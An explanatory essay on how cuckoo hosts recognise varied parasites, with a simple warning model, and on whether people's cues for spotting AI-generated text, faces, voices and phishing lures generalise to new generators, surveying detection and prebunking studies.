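The cuckoos' survival is another reason to doubt that rejection is so high everywhere. If a female lays 20 eggs a year, drongos would accept an average of 1.26 of them. Only about 20% of drongo nests survive, so she would raise one chick every four years. Lund and colleagues estimate that she might live eight or nine years, which gives her about two chicks in a lifetime. Those two would replace her and a mate only if both survived to breed, which is very unlikely. Yet African cuckoos remain fairly common. The researchers suggest that drongos at this site may be unusually well defended, and that cuckoos from elsewhere may maintain the local population.

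The drongos seem to make few mistakes despite the variety of their eggs. In 6 of the 114 trials, they threw out an egg of their own, in two cases along with the foreign one. But variety may have other disadvantages. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, note that some eggs may be less well camouflaged or less protected from the sun. When people introduced village weavers to places without the cuckoo that parasitises them, the weavers' eggs became less varied, which suggests that variety is a disadvantage when there is no parasite.

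Hosts can also respond to good mimicry by getting better at spotting small differences. Spottiswoode and Stevens compared the two defences in prinias and two other African warblers, the red-faced cisticola and the rattling cisticola. They measured how much eggs differed in colour, brightness and pattern, and combined these differences into a single score. The threshold in the table is the score below which a quarter of the rejected eggs fell, so a lower threshold means the hosts noticed smaller differences.

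| Host | Average difference between females' eggs | Threshold | Predicted rejection of cuckoo finch eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 0.65 | 0.47 | 49% |
| Rattling cisticola | 0.46 | 0.37 | – |
| Red-faced cisticola | 0.38 | 0.28 | 52% |

Prinias have the most varied eggs but are the least discriminating, while red-faced cisticolas have the least varied eggs but are the most discriminating. Varied eggs and careful discrimination seem to work about equally well as defences. Cuckoo finches do not parasitise the rattling cisticola at the site, perhaps because its defences have already defeated them, so there is no prediction for that species.

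With only three species, the two measures would fall in exactly opposite order by chance one time in six. The thresholds may also partly reflect the test method, because the researchers tested each host with eggs from its own species, and prinias may have received more obviously foreign eggs than the cisticolas. The researchers tried to limit this by giving all three species difficult matches.

Reed warblers could not quickly adopt varied eggs as a defence. A warbler can learn from its neighbours within hours, but it cannot change the type of egg it lays, so new types have to spread by natural selection. Lund and colleagues note that the common cuckoo's hosts have less varied eggs than drongos and reject fewer foreign eggs, possibly because they have evolved alongside their parasite for less time. For now, a cuckoo that lays a good copy of a reed warbler's egg has a fair chance of matching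 the next clutch too.

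## When does variety beat shared learning?

Varied eggs protect hosts because each cuckoo can match only some of them. Varied plumage could protect cuckoos in a similar way, because neighbours' warnings are then split among several forms, and a pair is less likely to have been warned about the one that visits its nest. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how much this helps a cuckoo, though it does not estimate the effect in any real population.

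### Spreading the warnings over several forms

Suppose a pair of hosts watches neighbours mob a cuckoo *m* times a season on average, at random moments. If a form makes up a share *x* of the cuckoos, the pair sees that form mobbed *mx* times on average, and the chance that it never does is e^(−*mx*). The chance that it gets at least one warning about the form is therefore

*W*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*mx*).

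The model treats one warning as enough to make a pair fully alert to that form. A pair that has seen only other forms mobbed gets a fraction *g* of full protection. If *g* is 0, a warning works against one form only, and if *g* is 1, a warning about any cuckoo works against all of them. Average protection against the form is then

*W*(*x*) + *g* × [1 − *W*(*x*)] × *W*(1 − *x*).

With three mobbings a season and equally common forms, this gives:

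| Number of forms | Protection if *g* = 0 | Protection if *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 78% | 86% |
| 5 | 45% | 70% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |

A second form helps the cuckoo only a little here, because most pairs see both forms mobbed. Protection drops below half only when pairs see fewer than about 0.7 mobbings per form. That takes five forms if pairs see three mobbings a season and 15 if they see ten.

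Generalisation matters more as the number of forms grows. Raising *g* from 0 to 0.5 adds about 9 percentage points of protection against two forms but 35 against ten. At *g* = 0.5, protection never falls below about 48%, however many forms there are. The 2012 experiment at Wicken Fen suggests that *g* is close to 0 for reed warblers and the two colours of cuckoo, although it could have missed a small amount of generalisation.

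### When one colour has an advantage of its own

One colour may be a better disguise than the other. Suppose unwarned hosts let a rufous female lay in 80% of the nests she tries and a grey female in 90%, perhaps because grey looks more like a hawk. Grey then has a fixed advantage *h* of 0.1. Suppose also that a warning cuts the share of nests a female can lay in by 40 percentage points, so *d* = 0.4.

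If *p* is the share of females that are grey, the two colours do equally well when the extra hostility that grey females meet cancels their advantage:

*d*(1 − *g*)[*W*(*p*) − *W*(1 − *p*)] = *h*.

The factor (1 − *g*) appears because, when warnings carry over from one colour to the other, hosts that have learned hostility towards the common colour also show some towards the rare one.

With three mobbings a season and *g* = 0, the two colours balance at 68% grey. By the end of the season, 87% of pairs have seen a grey cuckoo mobbed and 62% a rufous one, and females of each colour get into about 55% of nests. If *g* is 0.5, the balance is 82% grey.

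The rufous form disappears when even the first rufous female in a grey population does no better than the grey females, which happens when *d*(1 − *g*)(1 − e^(−*m*)) is no larger than *h*. In this example, it disappears if *g* is above about 0.74, or if grey's fixed advantage is above 0.38 and there is no carry-over.

Hosts would gain little if the rufous form disappeared. Grey females on their own would still get into 52% of nests, compared with 55% for both colours when *g* = 0. Both colours can persist even if having two barely helps cuckoos as a whole, because natural selection depends on how well grey and rufous females do relative to each other, not on whether a population with two colours does better than a population with one.

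The number of mobbings has a less obvious effect. The following table keeps *d* at 0.4, *h* at 0.1 and *g* at 0.

| Mobbings watched per season | Grey share at the balance |
|---|---|
| Below 0.29 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 93% |

The rufous form does best when pairs watch a moderate number of mobbings. If they watch very few, they are not hostile enough towards grey cuckoos to cancel the advantage of being grey. If they watch very many, most have seen even the rare colour mobbed, so being rare brings little protection.

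The model does not explain why rufous females are so rare in England. With three mobbings a season and no carry-over, *h* would have to be about 0.37 to hold them at 1%, just below the 0.38 at which they die out.

### How widely should a host generalise?

In the model, a higher *g* always gives a pair more protection, but a real host that responds to a wider range of appearances will also respond to more birds that are not parasites. Signal detection theory deals with this kind of trade-off.

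Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020), in *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems*, apply signal detection theory to hosts and their eggs. A host can reject a parasite's egg, accept it by mistake, reject one of its own by mistake, or keep its own. How often each happens depends on how much the two kinds of egg overlap in appearance and on the host's threshold, which is how different an egg must look before the host rejects it. If the overlap stays the same, a host with a stricter threshold rejects more foreign eggs but also more of its own.

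The same reasoning applies to adult birds. If a host gains *B* by driving off a parasite and loses *C* through a false alarm, attacking benefits it on average when the probability that the intruder is a parasite exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). A host that might be killed by a hawk should therefore need much stronger evidence before attacking than one that would only waste a minute on a harmless bird.

Suppose 10 cuckoos and 90 other birds come near a nest, and each cuckoo the hosts attack is worth one unit. The last three columns show the hosts' net gain under three different penalties for a false alarm.

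| Range of birds attacked | Cuckoos attacked | Other birds attacked | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.2 | Cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5 | 1 | 4.95 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 6.75 | 6 | 2 |
| Wide | 9 | 30 | 7.5 | 3 | −21 |

The best range shifts from wide to narrow as false alarms become more harmful. With only one cuckoo instead of ten, the wide range would do more harm than good even when false alarms were least harmful. This fits the contrast between prinias, which attack harmless lookalikes where parasitism is common, and reed warblers, which risk attacking a sparrowhawk.

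Predators face the same problem in reverse when they are unsure whether to attack or avoid a prey animal, such as one that might be either a distasteful species or a harmless mimic. Lynn (2005) used signal detection theory to describe this decision. *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli* reports a test with printed insects that ranged from fly-like to wasp-like. All except the full wasps came with a food reward. Birds that had learned to prefer flies chose the least wasp-like insects first. After about ten days they could tell every mimic from a wasp, but they still avoided mimics that were 75% wasp-like more than those that were 50% or less.

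The birds in that study generalised less and less as the likeness fell, so *g* in the warning model should depend on how different two forms look. The birds also became more discriminating with practice, so *g* may shrink as an animal gains experience.

Experience can also make hosts less tolerant. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe an experiment in which great reed warblers rejected close copies of their own eggs more often if they had first found an obviously foreign egg in the nest. Experience with one kind of egg thus affected their response to another, whereas the two-colour experiment found no such carry-over for adult cuckoos. But the warblers may have concluded that parasitism was likely and lowered their threshold for rejecting eggs, without learning anything about the second egg's appearance.

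Hosts can also generalise more in one direction than in another. According to Ruiz-Raya and Soler, some thrushes reject eggs that are browner than their own but not eggs that differ as much in the blue-green direction. These thrushes would reject brown eggs they had never seen before, but a parasite with bluer eggs could escape rejection. A new form therefore benefits from looking different only if it differs in a direction that hosts tolerate.

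### Distinct forms make errors easier to avoid

The conflict between misses and false alarms is weaker when appearances fall into separate categories. Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, compared four African hosts of the cuckoo finch. Zitting cisticola eggs are blue or white, with markings that are large or small and pale or dark, but never both large and dark, which gives six types. The features that tawny-flanked prinias and red-faced cisticolas use to recognise foreign eggs vary continuously, and the croaking cisticola has some features of each kind.

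Dixit and colleagues swapped one egg in each nest for another female's egg of the same species. Zitting cisticolas rejected 51 of 52 foreign eggs of a different type from their own, and accepted 35 of 38 of the same type. The birds threw out one of their own eggs in only 1 of 90 trials. After correcting for having given the birds too many matching eggs, the researchers estimated that zitting cisticolas would accept about 15% of foreign eggs, while the other three species would accept more than 35%.

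A host that judges eggs by type doesn't need to decide how much variation to tolerate within its own clutch. If the six types are equally common and the parasite copies them all, about 17% of its eggs should be accepted. Four species are too few to show that distinct types caused the low error rates, but differences in strictness alone should have reduced one kind of error and increased the other.

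The two colours of cuckoo are also fairly distinct, so a warbler could in principle learn one narrow rule for grey females and another for rufous ones. It would avoid many false alarms over birds that look vaguely like either, but it would need a separate warning about each colour.

### Can warnings keep up with new forms?

The model's protection figures apply at the end of the season, but a cuckoo that lays in May meets hosts that have had little time to learn. If mobbings come at a steady rate and a form receives *a* of them while it is present, average protection over that period is

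1 − (1 − e^(−*a*))/*a*.

With three mobbings a season, average protection against a single form is 68%, not 95%. Against two equally common forms it is 48%, and against ten it is 14%.

If *g* is 0, these averages are the same whether the forms are present together or replace one another. Ten forms that share a season receive 0.3 mobbings each, and so do ten forms that each last a tenth of the season. A parasite could therefore gain as much from changing its appearance as from having many appearances at once, if hosts were equally unprepared for each new one.

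A field experiment with wild tits gives an idea of how fast birds can learn about successive colours. For *Social transmission in the wild can reduce predation pressure on novel prey* (2021), Hämäläinen, Hoppitt and colleagues put coloured almond flakes in feeders in a Cambridgeshire wood. Each of three feeding stations offered two colours, one palatable and one bitter. The researchers used three pairs of colours in turn over one summer and swapped the feeders' positions daily, so that birds had to learn the colour rather than the place. Electronic tags identified 191 blue tits and great tits at the feeders.

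The tits took seven or eight days to learn each new pair, by which time fewer than 10% of visits were to the bitter colour. Birds were less likely to choose it if the companions they usually fed with had already visited that feeder. The researchers inferred what each bird had seen from which birds usually fed together, rather than recording it directly. These feeding associations predicted the birds' choices better than an assumption that every bird could learn equally from every other, which is reasonable evidence that they learned by watching.

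Practice with earlier colours did not noticeably speed up learning, since the first pair took seven days and the second and third took eight each. The comparison is rough, because the pairs may have differed in difficulty and young birds without experience kept arriving. If we count birds as unprotected for eight days after each change, a new colour every 80 days would leave them unprotected 10% of the time, one every 16 days half the time, and one every eight days or less all the time.

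The tits could also unlearn an aversion. After the researchers made the bitter blue flakes palatable, visits to the two colours evened out in nine days. Hämäläinen and colleagues estimated that 68% of the birds returned to blue after watching adults eat it. Shared learning therefore helps a population drop an outdated warning as well as spread a new one.

Cuckoos cannot outpace their hosts' learning in this way, because their plumage changes only over generations. But a colour that warblers have learned to recognise can become effective again each spring, because many of the breeding birds are newcomers that may not have seen cuckoos of either colour being mobbed.

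### Jays and digital moths

Four captive blue jays hunting moths on a computer screen provided direct evidence that an enemy's behaviour can make its victims more varied. In *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, Bond and Kamil (2002) gave each digital moth an artificial chromosome that determined its wing pattern. A jay earned food by pecking a moth hidden against a speckled background. Half the screens contained no moth, and on those the jay had to peck a green circle to move on.

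Each generation had 200 moths. Moths the jays overlooked were 2.5 times as likely to breed as the average moth they found. The program mixed the parents' chromosomes, added a few mutations and produced the next day's moths. Bond and Kamil ran this three times for 100 generations, each time starting from the same fairly uniform population.

The researchers needed two kinds of control to show that the jays gave rare patterns an advantage, and they simulated each 200 times. In one, moths bred at random. In the other, a formula based on the jays' average performance favoured moths that were hard to see, whether their pattern was rare or common.

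The moths that the jays hunted became harder to see, and their variety almost doubled, from 0.27 to 0.53 on the researchers' scale. All three hunted populations ended up more varied than those in which the formula rewarded only concealment, and two of the three were also more varied than the populations that bred at random. In those two, variety rose abruptly when mutations spread that changed the brightness or contrast of the whole wing, so the increase was not a steady response to hunting.

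Jays also missed well-hidden moths more often if these looked unlike the last moth they had found. This suggests that they used a search image, concentrating on the features of prey they had recently caught. Looking unlike the last moth made no detectable difference for moths that were easier to see. A cuckoo at the rim of a nest is not hidden in this way, so a warbler that ignores a rufous female has probably noticed her but failed to recognise her.

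An earlier experiment by Bond and Kamil matches the warning model more closely. Three fixed forms of moth persisted together, and when the researchers added a fourth that was about as hard to find, all four persisted. But another new form was so well hidden that the jays hardly ever found it, and it drove all the others to extinction. In the model's terms, its fixed advantage was larger than any benefit the other forms could get from being rare.

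The jays learned from their own successes and did not watch each other, so the experiment supports the general claim that prey or parasites can benefit from looking different from the common form, but not that shared learning produces this benefit.

### Learning from others what not to eat

Experiments with distasteful prey test shared learning directly, and many suggest that it favours prey that look alike. In *Social transmission of avoidance among predators facilitates the spread of novel prey*, Thorogood, Kokko and Mappes (2018) showed 15 wild-caught great tits a video of another great tit opening a paper packet marked with a square. The almond inside was so bitter that the bird in the video repeatedly wiped its beak. Another 15 great tits saw the packets but no bird.

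Each bird then searched an aviary floor for 24 bitter packets marked with squares and 24 palatable ones marked with crosses. The background also had crosses on it, so the palatable packets were harder to see. Watching the video cut the risk to the bitter packets by 32%. The birds that had watched it still ate fewer bitter packets on the next two days, without seeing the video again, which a temporary fright would not explain.

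Hämäläinen, Mappes and colleagues (2020) found in *Social learning within and across predator species reduces attacks* that blue tits and great tits could both learn from videos of either species. Blue tits had preferred squares before the experiment, so the video must have overcome that preference. If hosts can also learn from other species, they have more mobbings to watch, which would raise *m*.

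The 2012 hypothesis proposes that shared learning favours rare forms of cuckoo, but in distasteful prey it favours common forms. Tits that learn to recognise a distasteful insect leave it alone, so the common form gains protection, whereas warblers that learn to recognise a cuckoo attack it, so the common form loses protection. Thompson and Portugal (2025) describe a study in which wild-caught birds attacked a larger share of distasteful prey when it was rare. They also cite work on wood tiger moths in which great tits favoured the common form among red and white moths, though not among yellow ones.

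Thorogood and colleagues modelled the long-term effect. In their model, a predator that tastes distasteful prey learns to avoid it with probability *p*, and one that watches another do so learns with probability *qp*, where *q* measures how well watching works compared with tasting. In one example, 20% of the prey started out distasteful and conspicuous, and the rest were palatable and hidden. The hidden form replaced the conspicuous one if predators learned only for themselves, but the conspicuous form replaced the hidden one if they also learned from each other.

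Even where recognition harms the recognised animal, shared learning need not favour variety. Hämäläinen, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Social information use by predators*, point out that predators might learn from one another to search for common prey, which would help rare forms, or to identify rare forms that few of them had met, which would harm those forms. They also note that nobody had tested how far predators extend a socially learned aversion to similar-looking prey, so *g* was still unknown for predators.

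### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that hosts need to see a form mobbed only once. If they needed to see it twice, three mobbings a season would give 80% protection against one form but only 44% against two. A second colour would help cuckoos much more than it does in the first table. Reed warblers that watch a mobbing do not always mob more strongly afterwards, so seeing one may often not be enough.

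It also counts only females, although warblers may learn about grey from seeing neighbours mob males, which are grey. Suppose males account for half of the three mobbings. With *d* = 0.4, *h* = 0.1 and *g* = 0, the colours balance when 68% of all mobbings involve grey birds. Males supply 50 percentage points of this, so grey females need to supply only 18. Grey females therefore settle at about 36% of females instead of 68%. That is close to the 40% at the Hungarian site, but the inputs are invented and others would give a different figure.

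In the model, *m* does not depend on the number of cuckoos, but a real colour could lose its rarity advantage simply because the cuckoo population had declined. The model also treats the whole population as one neighbourhood, so it ignores local differences in which colour is rare.

Finally, the model covers only access to the nest. It leaves out what hosts learn from cuckoos at their own nests, their chance to reject the egg, and any effect of colour on males or on survival. Any of these could matter more than the three-percentage-point gain from a second colour in the example.

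## Do the signs by which people recognise AI deception go out of date?

Reed warblers that had watched their neighbours mob a grey cuckoo were no more ready to mob a rufous one. People who learn to recognise text, pictures or voices made by artificial intelligence (AI) could have the same problem. The programs that make these, called generators, differ in the flaws they leave, and developers keep replacing old generators with new ones. Someone who has learned to spot what one generator makes may not recognise what the next one makes.

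The equivalent of the two-colour experiment would be to train people on one generator and test them on another. Researchers have come close to this with text, but with faces they have mostly trained and tested people on the same generators. They also need to count false alarms (genuine items that people call fake), because a person who called everything fake would never miss a fake.

### Text from an unfamiliar system

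Some of the signs people use were never reliable. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which people judged whether a person or an AI had written a self-description. Participants took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, although both were equally common in the AI's texts. In further experiments, people judged AI texts that exploited such beliefs to be more human than texts written by humans. This work predates ChatGPT, so few participants can have had much practice at recognising AI writing.

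Practice seems to make a large difference. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), readers judged 60 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same subjects. Four people who did not use AI for writing detected 57% of the AI articles but also called about 52% of the human ones AI, so they did little better than chance. Five people who often used AI for writing detected 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled 3% of the human ones. They had no training, and nobody told them which answers were right.

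These five experts then read four more batches of 60 articles, in which the AI articles came from other systems or were reworded to look less like AI writing. One expert did far worse than the others on the last two batches, and the table shows that person's results separately.

| AI articles | Detected, average of five experts | False alarms, average | Detected by the expert who did worst overall | Detected by majority vote |
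|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 87% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 93% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 17% | 97% |
| o1-pro, made to look human | 74% | 7% | 0% | 100% |

The Claude articles are the closest match to the second colour of cuckoo, because four of the five experts had never used Claude. Three of those four still detected at least 97% of the Claude articles. The fourth detected 97% of the GPT-4o articles but 80% of the Claude ones, and their false alarm rate rose from zero to 30%. This expert relied more than the others on words that AI overuses, and did not know which words Claude overuses.

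The expert in the separate column had no trouble with Claude but failed with o1-pro, an OpenAI system released during the study. This expert took informal language as a sign of a human writer, and o1-pro often wrote informally. The expert had not mentioned formality in the previous two batches. The failure therefore came from something new and misleading in the text, not just from the loss of a familiar clue. This makes o1-pro's informality more like the cuckoo's hawk-like barring than like an unfamiliar colour.

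The majority vote remained almost as accurate because the experts looked for different things. One noticed that AI articles kept naming people Emily or Sarah, another considered whether quotations sounded natural, and a third looked at how well the article flowed. The other four experts each detected between 87% and 100% of the articles made to look human. If their mistakes were unrelated, at least three of the four would be right about 97% of the time. A new kind of text would have to avoid several sets of signs at once to fool such a group, but most people read their messages alone.

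Russell and colleagues tested only five experts, and recruited four of them because their backgrounds were similar to that of someone who had already done well. The articles were also long enough to contain many clues, and a short message might contain fewer. All three AI systems date from 2024, so the results do not show how well the same people would do with text from later systems.

### Faces and their flaws

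The flaws in AI-generated faces have changed a great deal from one generator to another. For *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 100 faces from each of five generators and listed 18 flaws. The table shows how common five of them were. The figures for glasses and earrings cover only faces that had them.

| Flaw | StyleGAN2 (2020) | StyleGAN3 (2021) | GRAM-HD (2023) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
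|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses differ left and right | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% | none | none |
| Earrings differ left and right | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% | 20–50% | none |
| Odd teeth | 1–20% | 20–50% | 20–50% | none | none |
| Hair merges with skin | 20–50% | over 50% | 20–50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
| Whole picture too perfect | none | none | none | over 50% | over 50% |

StyleGAN2's faces showed 13 of the 18 flaws, but only two of those 13 also appeared in GPT-5's faces, so a person who had memorised all 13 would find the other 11 no help in recognising GPT-5's. A different person labelled each generator's faces, which may account for some of the differences, although one of the researchers reviewed all the labels.

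Guo and colleagues then tested 524 people, each on faces from only one of the generators. Some received general training on all five generators, while others learned only about the one they would be tested on. The next table shows how often people judged single faces correctly, half of them real, before and after training.

| Generator | General training | Training on that generator |
|---|---|---|
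| StyleGAN2 | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% |
| GRAM-HD | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% |
| GPT-5 | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% |

General training did not make people better at judging images from GPT-5, and it made them worse at judging those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. It also raised false alarms on real photographs in the groups tested on StyleGAN3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5. Training on the same generator used in the test caused no detectable rise in false alarms. There was no untrained group, so practice may explain part of the improvement, but it cannot explain why generator-specific training worked better for the two newest generators.

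Specific training is hard to apply online because people rarely know which generator made a picture. Nobody in the experiment learned about one generator and then judged faces from another, so it also did not test what happens when people guess the generator wrong.

Forgetting does not seem to be the main problem. When 342 of the participants returned five months later, their accuracy had not fallen significantly. But the faces still came from the same generator, and outside an experiment a newer one might have replaced it by then.

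Images from newer generators are not always harder to detect. Before any training, people were better at detecting GPT-5's faces than StyleGAN2's, probably because an over-polished look is easier to notice than a small flaw near an ear. But this may depend on the kind of picture. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* bases the claim in its title on images of celebrities made with ChatGPT and DALL·E.

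### More skill or more suspicion?

Training often makes people more suspicious of real material as well as fake. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025), 184 people judged real faces and faces generated by StyleGAN2 and a diffusion model, the type of generator that includes Stable Diffusion. Trained participants detected more of the fakes than a control group did, but they also mistook more real faces for fakes.

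Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found a similar shift with StyleGAN3. People with ordinary ability detected 31% of the fakes without training, while a separate group detected 51% after five minutes of training on visible flaws. But the trained group did no better than chance at telling fake faces from real ones, so it must have called about half the real faces fake too. Untrained people had found the fake faces more convincing than the real ones, and training removed that bias. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, detected 41% without training and 64% with it, and the trained ones beat chance.

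A newer method trains people to look at the whole face instead of its flaws. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught 45 people to consider qualities such as how symmetrical, memorable and expressive a face looked. All improved, and average accuracy nearly doubled. A separate group that took the test twice without training showed that practice did not explain the gain.

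These qualities may remain useful for spotting AI faces longer than mismatched earrings do. According to Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*, generators learn patterns shared by millions of faces, so the faces they produce tend towards the average. A developer could fix mismatched earrings without changing that tendency. But Dawel and colleagues used StyleGAN faces, and Dawel says in the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* that they still have to find out whether the training works on other AI-generated faces.

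Advice about faces can even conflict. Rehman and colleagues told people that a face with mismatched halves might be fake, whereas Dawel's team taught that AI faces tend to be more symmetrical than real ones. Both could be right, since a face can be too regular overall and still have one badly drawn ear. But a person who remembers only that symmetry matters could easily apply the rule backwards.

### Voices that people no longer trust

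The largest comparison over time tests whether people can tell real voices from fake ones. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 online game in which players hear a clip and decide whether it is real. The earlier version had 472 players and fakes from 13 systems, while the new one had 1,768 players and fakes from 138 systems.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
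| Fake clips that players called fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Genuine clips that players called fake | 27.3% | 35.9% |

Players detected almost as many fakes as before but mistook more genuine recordings for fakes. Detection varied between systems, and players detected only 61% of fakes from commercial services, the hardest group. Growing distrust may not fully explain the rise in false alarms, because at least some of the genuine recordings were new and may have sounded less natural.

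The rule used earlier to combine a warbler's expectations with what it sees also applies here. In 2021, when a player called a clip fake, the odds that it was fake rose by a factor of 72.9/27.3, or about 2.7. By 2026, they only doubled. If one phone call in 100 used a fake voice, and people judged calls as the 2026 players judged clips, 98% of the calls they suspected would be genuine. These would be false alarms, like those of prinias that treat harmless bishops as cuckoo finches.

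Practice with many systems seemed to help slightly. Players were told the right answer after each clip, and accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15. The game included 138 systems, so players would mostly have encountered different ones, and some of what they learned probably carried over from one system to another. But better players may also have been more likely to keep playing.

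Short training can fail even when the generator stays the same. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, played 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of recordings labelled as human or AI. The AI recordings came from GPT-SoVITS V3, which also made the AI voices in the test. Listeners hardly improved, although their brain responses to the two kinds of speech became more distinct. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), however, reports modest gains from teaching people to listen for cues such as pauses and audible breaths.

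People who are good at spotting one kind of fake may also be no better at spotting another. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* concludes that people do not have a single ability that covers both. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners recognised 61% of AI clips as fake and 67% of real ones as real. For voices, knowing the speaker may matter more than general skill at spotting fakes. The listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* did not know the speakers, and the paper notes that a copy of a friend's or partner's voice might be less convincing.

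### Phishing messages with different stories

Phishing messages try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Researchers have tested these messages, unlike faces and voices, in a large field trial with many different lures, so we can see whether caution about one lure extends to the next.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. Employees received one simulated phishing message in each of eight months in 2023, and the trial used ten lures in total. The organisation randomly assigned people to a control group or one of four kinds of training. Employees in the training groups saw a lesson when they clicked the link, while those in the control group saw an error page.

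Training lowered the share of people who clicked by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. Which lure people received made a much larger difference, as five of the ten lures show.

| Lure | Control group clicked | Training groups clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| New dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
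| New vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Across all employees, failure rates ranged from 1.8% to 30.8% depending on the message, a gap about 17 times as large as the average benefit of training. Even messages with similar themes had very different failure rates: 7.6% for one about enrolling for benefits and 30.8% for the one about vacation.

Hundreds of employees who had avoided seven lures clicked on the eighth. Some would have done so by chance, so these clicks don't all show a failure to generalise. About 13% of people clicked on the average message. If everyone had been equally vulnerable, roughly two thirds would have clicked at least once in eight months, but only 56% did. Some people were therefore consistently harder to fool, or opened fewer emails.

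The trial is weaker evidence of what good training could achieve, because most people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Two training groups saw advice about the message that had fooled them and two saw general advice, but neither kind was consistently better. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later than those who received one but never finished. Those who finished may have been more careful to begin with, though completing a lesson without interactive exercises brought no such benefit.

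In the trial by Ho and colleagues, the best lure caught more than twice as many people as the average one. This suggests that attackers would benefit from variety, because if AI makes it easy to try many stories, they can keep the one that works best. The trial did not compare lures written by AI with lures written by people, so it cannot show whether AI makes phishing more varied or more persuasive.

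### Signs that serve the deceiver's aim

Odd wording, malformed hands and mismatched earrings are by-products of how a generator works. Such flaws can disappear with a software update or a different prompt, according to Scientific American. A deceiver loses nothing when they disappear, but a fraudster who stops demanding money does not get paid. Müller and Choong mention romance fraud, cryptocurrency scams and a fake video call that cost a company $25 million. These look and sound quite different, but they all end with someone handing over money.

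A sign of purpose helps only if genuine messages seldom contain it. All ten lures in the phishing trial tried to get people to click a link, but ordinary work emails contain links too. A link is therefore a poor warning sign, just as yellow eyes are a poor way to recognise a cuckoo because sparrowhawks also have them.

An urgent demand for a secret payment should be much more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of fraudulent calls include one but only one genuine call in 1,000 does. Such a demand would multiply the odds of fraud by 500, whereas the players' impression of a voice only doubled the odds that it was fake. If one call in 100 were fraudulent, a call with such a demand would have an 83% chance of being fraud. The sign would work equally well whichever generator made the voice, or if a human impostor made the call.

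This argument is untested, because none of these trials compared people who had learned signs of purpose with people who had learned surface flaws. A fraudster may also hide their aim until the victim trusts them. And some deception involves no request that would stand out. Müller and Choong also mention political phone calls with AI-generated voices, which can succeed just by making people believe something false.

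When a deceiver wants money, people can also check the request without judging how it looks or sounds. Someone who hangs up and rings a relative on a known number does not need to recognise a cloned voice, just as a warbler that knows its own eggs can reject a foreign one without recognising the cuckoo. Nobody can check every call this way, but a demand for money is a good reason to check.

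## Can shared warnings protect people from AI tactics they have not met?

A warning about what a deceiver wants may stay useful longer than a warning about mismatched earrings, but people still have to apply it to messages they have never seen. Psychologists have tested a method called inoculation, or prebunking, in which they warn people about a manipulation technique and show them a weak example before they encounter it. The protection might be as narrow as the reed warblers' lessons about one colour of cuckoo, or it might extend to new topics and even new techniques.

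### New topics and new techniques

In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) report five experiments with 11,759 people. In the first, participants read a text that prepared them for the false claim that scientists disagree about the cause of global warming, then saw a petition making that claim. The second used *Bad News*, a game in which players learn six common techniques of misinformation by spreading it themselves. The other three used short videos about how people use emotional language to mislead.

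The text and the petition were about the same claim, so the first experiment could not show whether protection carries over to other claims. The videos provide better evidence, because people who had watched one were better at telling manipulative social media posts from neutral ones, even though the lesson was a video and the posts were new to them.

Maertens and colleagues conclude that inoculation protected people against a wide range of techniques as well as new examples. The evidence of protection against new techniques is weaker, because the video experiments concentrated on emotional language. Someone who spots emotional language in a post on an unfamiliar topic is like a warbler that recognises a second grey cuckoo, while spotting a technique that the lesson never mentioned would be more like recognising a rufous one.

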